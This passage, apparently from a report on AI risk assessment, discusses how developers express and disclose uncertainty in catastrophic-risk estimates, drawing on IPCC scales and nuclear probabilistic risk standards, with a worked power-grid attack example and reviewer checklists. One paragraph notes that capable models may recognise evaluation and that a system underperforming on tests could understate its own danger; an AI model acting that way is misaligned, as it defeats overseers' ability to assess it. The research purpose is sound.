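Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each scenario in a band, with likelihood levels a factor of ten apart, because exact probabilities would imply too much precision. They accept less detail on each scenario in return for covering more of them, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Bands also help assessors with little data to agree. But a single band can hide uncertainty just as a point estimate can. The grid example's 90 per cent range spans five bands of that width, so an assessor who ticks only one leaves out the other four. Judging each scenario by its own band can also hide the total risk. Ten scenarios that each fall between 0.001 and 0.01 attacks a year together come to between 0.01 and 0.1, so the total exceeds the developer's threshold even though every scenario meets it.

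The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. On the likelihood scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 per cent. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C, and gave that judgement only medium confidence. It gave its central range high confidence, so a reader could see that it was less sure about the upper limit. AI analysts could also rate likelihood and confidence separately, but they should not copy the IPCC's likelihood scale. Its lowest category ends at 1 per cent, about where the grid developer's threshold lies, so 0.009 and 0.00001 attacks a year would get the same words. The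 confidence scale also does not show how much higher the true risk might be.

A developer can also publish scenarios without probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but not assign them probabilities. A detailed scenario is useful even without odds because it can show where someone could have stopped the harm. In one scenario by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and makes it in a borrowed laboratory, which suggests monitoring laboratory supplies after suspicious queries. But a developer cannot compare a scenario with a threshold, and a vivid story may frighten people more than its likelihood warrants. Partly for that second reason, Carpenter and colleagues pair their scenario writers with underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that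 people who have imagined many disasters may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

Finally, a developer can decline to give a figure. This is reasonable when there is no agreed method and no data, as with attacks that an AI agent starts without human instruction, provided the developer says so and limits the model's use accordingly. It is less reasonable if the developer then approves the release as though the risk were small.

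| Form | Entry for the grid example on present evidence | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with range | 0.014 attacks a year, 95th percentile about 0.04 to 0.07 | Results under other structures |
| Band | 0.01 to 0.1 a year | How much probability lies outside the band |
| Likelihood and confidence | Very unlikely in a given year, low confidence | Whether the risk meets the threshold |
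| Scenario | Attackers enter the network, reach the controls and shut them down | How often to expect it |
| No number | Too little evidence to estimate | Any basis for comparison |

### Why publish numbers anyway

Mistakes are easier to find in numerical estimates than in verbal ones. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of ten times the damage is hard to defend if yearly losses do not change. Numbers also make it easier to see where experts disagree. Two analysts who both call a risk "moderate" may differ by a factor of a hundred and not find out until they write down their estimates for each step. Regulators in other fields use numbers for the same reasons. American aviation rules, for instance, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

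The argument against publishing a single number is that readers trust it more than they should and keep repeating it without its caveats, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study. This is a strong reason to keep a lone figure out of headlines, but a weaker reason to withhold the calculation, because outsiders can correct an estimate only if they can see it. A developer whose figure fails one of the checks above can still publish the range, the inputs and the result under each rival assumption, and leave the single figure out of the summary.

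Developers may also worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020, in five experiments with more than 5,000 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range around a figure noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. A vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The figures were about topics such as unemployment, so the results may not fully apply to forecasts of catastrophe.

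Words alone convey probability ranges poorly. In a 2009 experiment by David Budescu and colleagues, people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the panel intended, even when they had the panel's definitions in front of them. In later work by the same group in 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

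Readers also interpret ranges differently. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2015 that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others, especially those who are good with numbers, expect the middle to be most likely. Both groups would misread the grid example, because the middle of its range is about 0.037 attacks a year but half the probability lies below 0.002. A developer can prevent these misreadings by stating the range together with the mean and the 28 per cent chance that the rate is above the threshold.

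## Writing the requirement and checking published reports against it

A developer could adopt all of these practices voluntarily, but the European, Californian and New York rules don't require it to publish even a range. A regulator, insurer or company board that wants a proper statement of uncertainty has to write the requirement itself. Nuclear engineers have had a model for this since 2002, when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first standard for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The standard, now published jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS), requires more work when a decision depends more heavily on the estimate, which is also a sensible principle for AI.

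### How the nuclear standard grades parameter uncertainty

The 2009 version of the standard, which Drouin and colleagues used for their guidance, has three grades called capability categories.

| Category | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I | A point estimate for each, with a range or a discussion of how uncertain it is | A point estimate, with an interval and a reason for its width |
| II | A mean and a distribution for each significant input | A mean that accounts for shared evidence, calculated from the significant inputs |
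| III | A mean and a distribution for every input | A mean and a distribution calculated from every input |

An input is significant if the risk would more than double if the event it describes were certain to happen, or if it contributes more than about 0.5 per cent of the risk. Under the standard, analysts can also concentrate on the accident sequences that together make up 95 per cent of the risk, plus any single sequence that makes up more than 1 per cent. A Category II mean can therefore leave out a few per cent of the total risk, and the NRC accepts this.

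Even under Category I, the analyst has to calculate the result to the Category II standard if inputs that share evidence matter to the main accident sequences. Drouin and colleagues also warn that a point estimate is a problem when it isn't a mean. Under these rules, the power-grid analyst could not have stopped at Category I, because the three steps rest on the same practice tasks.

ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explains that the committee removed the third category in the 2022 edition because Category II already requires refined, realistic analysis of whatever matters to the risk. The committee didn't want to discourage further work, but saw no reason to keep the category in a standard that sets minimum requirements. ANS (2024) lists the removal among the significant changes of 2022, and the 2024 edition made only small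 changes.

The standard specifies what an analyst must address and leaves the method to guidance. This lets methods improve without a new edition, but a requirement can exist for years before anyone explains how to meet it. The first edition came out in 2002, but the NRC didn't issue formal guidance on uncertainty until 2009. An AI requirement written today would face a similar gap, because analysts have no agreed method for most of the steps.

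An AI regulator couldn't simply adopt the nuclear standard. According to ANS, it explicitly excludes accidents that people cause on purpose, such as sabotage and terrorism, which are the main subject of AI misuse models. But a section added in 2022 on judging whether a newly developed method is technically adequate suits AI risk modelling well, because nearly all of the field's methods are new.

### A requirement in three grades

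A requirement for AI could keep three grades but change the purpose of the third. In a reactor assessment, moving from significant inputs to all inputs can mean finding distributions for a very large number of minor components. AI risk models are much smaller. SaferAI's ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert, and the grid model has four inputs. Once the ranges exist, a computer can easily carry all of them through the calculation. Full propagation therefore belongs in the second grade, and the third can require evidence from people the developer doesn't control, which is harder to get.

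Jackson and colleagues argue that some uses of a risk model need stronger evidence than others. A rough or low estimate can be good enough for choosing which safeguard to improve first, but enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds. The draft below sorts estimates by use.

| Clause | Grade 1: choosing priorities | Grade 2: approving a release that the developer can withdraw | Grade 3: approving an irreversible release, or relying on safeguards to meet the threshold |
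|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | State each value, its range, the evidence for both, and whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value | Give every input a distribution, simulate them together, and report the mean, the 95th percentile and the chance of exceeding the threshold | Meet Grade 2, and have a panel that the reviewer chose estimate the most important inputs without seeing the developer's figures |
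| Shared evidence | Report the result with related inputs fully linked and fully separate | Use one draw for all inputs that rest on the same evidence | Meet Grade 2, and collect separate evidence for the inputs whose link changes the verdict |
| Structure | List the structural choices and the likely bias of each | Publish the result under every credible alternative that could cross the threshold, alone and combined | Meet Grade 2, and compare the result with a model that a separate team built in a different form |
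| Omissions | List them, with a reason for each | Bound each one or state that no bound exists, describe the search, and state the room left under the threshold | Meet Grade 2, have outsiders repeat the search, and identify protections that work against unlisted causes |

A Grade 1 estimate can rank risks or show that a risk is too high. It can't show that a risk is acceptable, because it lists omissions without giving their size. A developer has to raise the estimate to Grade 2 before using it to approve a release. A short written argument could be enough instead if the omissions are plainly minor and the estimate is less than a tenth of the threshold, both when related inputs are linked and when they are treated separately. The NRC treats its clearest cases in much the same way.

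The developer has to choose the grade, the threshold and the starting distributions before it runs the tests. In the grid example, the choice between two common starting distributions decided whether the first estimate passed, so a developer that chose after seeing the results could pick the one that passes. It could give its choices to the reviewer beforehand or publish them with a date.

Whether anyone can enforce a clause depends on its verbs. The ASME/ANS standard includes an appendix on the meaning of its action verbs, partly for readers whose first language isn't English. If a clause requires a developer to "consider" model uncertainty, any paragraph that mentions it is enough to comply. If the clause instead requires the developer to "publish the result under every credible alternative", a reviewer can show noncompliance by naming a missing alternative. People may still disagree about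 which alternatives are "credible", so the clause should also specify who settles disputes.

Grade 3 covers reliance on safeguards because a developer can otherwise lower its estimate by assuming that a filter works. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a fire watch, in which a plant posts someone to watch for fires while a barrier is down. This makes sense for fires that grow slowly but is useless against a sudden electrical explosion. Similarly, a company whose staff review suspicious accounts may stop an attack that takes weeks to plan, but not one where the user needs a single answer.

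If no one can predict how well a measure will work, the guidance allows the plant owner to assume some loss of performance, show that the risk would still be acceptable, and monitor the plant to confirm that the loss stays within that assumption. The monitoring target has to be achievable with the data the plant will have. An AI developer could assume that its filter misses at most 5 per cent of harmful requests. Testers would need 59 blocked attempts in a row to support this with 95 per cent confidence, or about 3,000 if the developer assumed a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent. The attempts would also have to resemble those of real attackers, who change their approach when the filter blocks them.

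### A disclosure filled in

Drouin and colleagues list what a plant owner's submission should contain: the scope of the assessment and the reasons for leaving anything out, the thresholds, the effect of parameter uncertainty, the relevant sources of model uncertainty, the significant assumptions, and a statement of why the result is acceptable. An owner who used another process has to explain why it is equivalent. If the total combines several kinds of risk, the owner also reports each one separately.

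A one-page version for the grid example might look like this. It includes the results of thirty more practice tasks, six of them successful, and gives a range of 0.1 to 1.7 attempts a year instead of a single value.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public release that the developer can withdraw (Grade 2) |
| Threshold | Mean of at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, fixed before testing |
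| Result for modelled attacks | Mean 0.0054; 95th percentile about 0.018; about a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold |
| Result with bribed employees | 0.0074, which includes an upper bound of 0.002 |
| Attempts a year | Mean 0.5, range 0.1 to 1.7, most likely 0.3; analyst's judgement |
| Chance of success at each step | Mean 0.2; 33 practice tasks with six successes, starting from Beta(1,1) |
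| Shared evidence | One unknown chance for all three steps; the mean for modelled attacks would be 0.0040 with separate ones |
| Other starting distribution | Beta(0.5,0.5) gives 0.0048 for modelled attacks |
| Key assumptions, with bribery included | Attackers have one route into the network (0.0114 with two); they try each step once (0.0305 with two tries) |
| Omissions without a bound | An AI agent attacks without human instruction; attacks on several companies at once |
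| Covered elsewhere | Theft of the AI system, in a separate estimate |
| Room left under the threshold | 0.0026 a year for everything omitted |
| Outside review | None yet |
| Decision and next step | No release until outside experts estimate how likely attackers are to get a second try |

The new range for attempts has little effect on the chance of exceeding the threshold and raises the 95th percentile only from 0.016 to about 0.018. Attempts are the vaguest input, but the uncertainty about the steps matters more because it is cubed.

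The form also changes the question for the outside experts. Without bribery, the verdict changed when the possibility of a second try at every step had a weight of 20 per cent. With the bound for bribery included, the estimate is only 0.0026 below the threshold. The second-try model would add 0.0231, so the verdict now changes at a weight of 0.0026/0.0231, or about 11 per cent. An expert who puts the chance of a second try at 15 per cent would have approved the release on the earlier figures but would block it on these. Neither the headline mean nor its range shows the weight at which the verdict changes.

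### What a reviewer checks

The NRC's reviewers start with scope, because an unjustified gap there can end the review. They then compare the mean and its distribution with the threshold before examining the modelling assumptions. They don't refuse immediately if the comparison goes badly, because they may need to examine the assumptions before they can judge the owner's justification. They also ask the owner for more information during the review and record the answers. Reviewers of AI risk reports could follow the same order.

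| Check | Sign of failure | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and omissions | An empty list of exclusions, or "negligible" with no figure | A bound for each item, or a statement that none exists |
| Headline figure | "Best estimate" with no explanation | Whether it is a mean, a median or a most likely value |
| Ranges | No stated basis, or the same width for every input | The evidence behind each range, and each expert's original answer |
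| Shared evidence | The reported mean equals the product of the input means | The source of each input |
| Distribution shape | A hard upper limit just above the best guess | The result with a higher limit |
| Structure | No alternative run, or only alternatives that lower the risk | The alternative most likely to raise it |
| Safeguards | A large reduction with no chance that the safeguard fails | Results of attempts to defeat it |
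| Simulated experts | The AI system under assessment supplied the estimates | Estimates from people, or from an unrelated system |
| Record of surprises | No entries after months of use | Who keeps the record and what counts as an entry |

The fourth check takes a minute. In the grid example, a reported mean of 0.004 would show that the analyst had treated the three steps as separate unknowns, which is correct only if each step has its own evidence. A mean above the product wouldn't show that the analyst had treated the steps as linked, because it could also come from a mistake.

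The check on simulated experts addresses a problem that nuclear reviewers never had. Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models to estimate the risk of language models is circular, and that more capable systems may become better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A system that underperforms in tests could also give low estimates of its own danger. Using an older or unrelated system for the estimates reduces the problem, but systems trained on similar data may share blind spots.

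When there are no outcomes to compare a model with, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether it is stable. A reviewer can vary one input over its plausible range and see how much the result moves. If it hardly moves, an error in that input matters less. The reviewer can also calculate each input's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the result over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the ranking of the inputs changes completely when a second panel supplies the numbers, the developer shouldn't use the model to choose safeguards. A stable model can still be wrong, because these checks don't compare it with real outcomes.

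### Why developers gain from narrow ranges

A rule based on the mean gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty. Suppose a developer's risk estimate is lognormal, with a median at a tenth of the threshold. If the developer honestly puts the 95th percentile at 100 times the median, the mean is five times the threshold, but if it reports 30 times instead, the mean falls below the threshold and it passes. The median is the same either way, so a reviewer who looks only at the central estimate won't notice. Rules based on a high percentile, or on whether a developer can rule out a danger, also reward narrow ranges.

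An uncertainty range can narrow without anyone lying. The analyst makes many small choices, such as which experts to invite, how long to discuss their disagreements and where to put the upper limit of a distribution. If narrowing the range makes the release easier, these choices will tend to narrow it. For instance, an analyst who ignores shared evidence may see this as a simplification.

The law adds a smaller incentive to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a developer up to a million dollars for each violation of its own published framework, but notes that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. A company can break a promise to keep the mean below a stated number, but probably not a promise to manage risk appropriately.

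A reviewer can ask other experts for the same inputs without showing them the developer's figures. The reviewer has to choose and pay the experts, because a developer that picks its own panel can pick people who agree with it. The new panel doesn't need to estimate every input. In the grid example, the most valuable question is how likely attackers are to get a second try, and the reviewer already knows that the verdict changes at 11 per cent. If six experts all answer above 30 per cent, or all below 5 per cent, their answers are enough to settle the verdict. If their answers lie on both sides of 11 per cent, the developer doesn't know whether it meets its threshold and should say so.

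A reviewer can also check whether a developer's earlier ranges contained the truth. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but a developer can forecast quantities that become known within weeks or months, such as how many practice tasks its next system will complete or how many ways around a filter outsiders will find in the first month. Suppose a developer gives 90 per cent ranges for ten such quantities. If the ranges are well calibrated and the errors are unrelated, the chance that six or fewer contain the truth is 1.3 per cent. That chance rises to 62 per cent if each range has only a 60 per cent chance of containing the truth. Ten forecasts are therefore enough to catch most cases of overconfidence this serious, but not most mild cases.

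Correcting for overconfidence can change an estimate substantially. If a developer's 90 per cent ranges contain the truth 60 per cent of the time and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges should be almost twice as wide on that scale. A 95th percentile reported at 10 times the median should then be about 90 times the median, and the mean should rise from 2.7 to 42 times the median, a factor of 16. That correction is too large to apply mechanically on the basis of ten forecasts, but it is a good reason to demand better evidence for the upper end of the range.

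Counting hits lets a developer raise its score by giving absurdly wide ranges on questions that don't affect any decision. The interval score, a standard rule among forecasters, prevents this. For a 90 per cent range, the score is the width of the range plus, if the truth falls outside it, 20 times the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range. Lower scores are better. Suppose one developer forecasts that a system will complete 10 to 30 per cent of a set of tasks, and another forecasts 5 to 50 per cent. They score 20 and 45 if the system completes 20 per cent, and 220 and 45 if it completes 40 per cent.

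The factor of 20 makes the rule reward honesty. Raising the upper end of the range by one point always adds one to the score, but it also subtracts 20 when the truth lies well above that end. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance that the truth lies above it is more than one in 20. The forecaster does best by setting the upper end at the 95th percentile of what they believe and, by the same reasoning, the lower end at the 5th.

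Scoring has two limits. A developer that predicts test results well may still be overconfident about how criminals behave, because the two predictions require different knowledge. A company also gains much less from a good score than from a major release, so scoring can expose a habit of giving narrow ranges without removing the incentive to give them. Publishing the scores would help, because customers and insurers could then see which developers' ranges to trust.

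A reviewer can also give developers a reason to justify their ranges. If a developer gives no basis for the range around a rate, the reviewer could substitute a default range, published in advance, with a 95th percentile 30 times the median. The mean would then be 8.5 times the median. A developer with evidence that the 95th percentile is only 10 times the median would report a mean 2.7 times the median, so collecting the evidence would cut its reported risk by about two-thirds. The default is arbitrary, and a developer could respond by lowering its median instead. But the current arrangement also has a default, since it treats a missing range as no uncertainty.

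### What this costs

SaferAI estimates that the work takes up to a month of part-time expert time for each risk model, so one panel covering all nine of its cyber models would need up to nine such months. The experts are also hard to find. At the response rate in SaferAI's cyber study, a second, independent panel of the same size would require approaching roughly 43 more people. Jackson and colleagues report that people with both deep knowledge of a field and enough understanding of AI are especially rare, and that participants in their workshop thought risk modelling and AI evaluation were under-resourced.

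A developer that released several models a year wouldn't have to repeat the whole exercise each time. SaferAI's experts estimate each input for every level of AI ability, so analysts can assess a new system by looking up the estimates that match its test results. The experts mostly need to do this work only once, until something makes the estimates obsolete. That would happen if the best systems completed a benchmark in full, because the estimates wouldn't cover more capable systems. Jackson and colleagues note that the best systems are completing benchmarks in full increasingly often.

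Developers could also share some inputs. The number of criminal groups that attempt a kind of attack doesn't depend on which company's model they use, so one panel could estimate it for everyone. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of reusing common components between risk models, which would make the results easier to compare. Developers would also no longer choose those inputs themselves. But a single mistake would then affect every developer's estimate in the same direction, and comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal it, so more than one panel should estimate each shared input.

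Tests are cheaper than experts for some questions but don't help with others. Extra practice tasks lowered the grid estimate without any expert time, but they gave no information about second tries. A reviewer with a small budget can ask the developer to run more tests on the inputs that tests can measure, and keep the experts for one or two assumptions that could change the decision. For Grade 1, the analyst's own time may be enough. A month of expert work would be wasted on a scenario that the analyst could rule out in an afternoon with a bounding analysis.

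### How published documents fare

The broadest independent review covers companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median was 17 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to what a disclosure form would cover.

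Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company with weak governance can copy most of what it needs from its competitors, but this won't work for risk analysis, where even the combined best practice of all twelve companies reaches only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need practices that people are still developing. This supports phasing in a requirement, starting with the clauses that need no new method, such as those asking developers to list their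 exclusions or say whether their headline figure is a mean.

Two of the weakest areas correspond to rows of the checklist. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks and tended to concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and hacking, which is a failure on completeness. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reviewer can't tell whether a mean of 0.0054 meets a threshold defined only by a word.

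The frameworks also provide little basis for review inside the companies. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Some companies weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. A disclosure form needs the same kind of record, so readers can see when a range narrowed and what evidence justified it.

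These scores are evidence of what companies promise to do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The criteria build on a risk management framework that SaferAI helped to develop, so companies that manage risk in other ways may score worse than they deserve. The review also dates from 2025. A company with a thin framework could still write a thorough report on a particular model.

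Much of the checklist doesn't apply to company statements about particular models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra, because the decisions on those models depended on what each might be able to do, not on an estimate of how often it would cause harm. If OpenAI had given a probability in its first statement about Astra, outsiders could have scored the forecast about three weeks later, when the company reached its conclusion. After several such forecasts, they would know how much weight to give the company's doubts.

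SaferAI attempts a numerical estimate in its cyber models. The models meet most of Grade 1 and the part of Grade 2 that covers distributions and simulation. They fall short of the rest of Grade 2 because they only partly account for shared evidence, leave uncertainty about their structure out of their ranges, and give unmodelled paths no chance of success. This grade is consistent with SaferAI's advice against using the exact numbers for decisions.

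METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that disclosing a structural choice need not be difficult. METR published the model's time horizon under all three scoring rules, which met the Grade 2 clause on structure for that one choice, although the time horizon is an estimate of ability, not risk.
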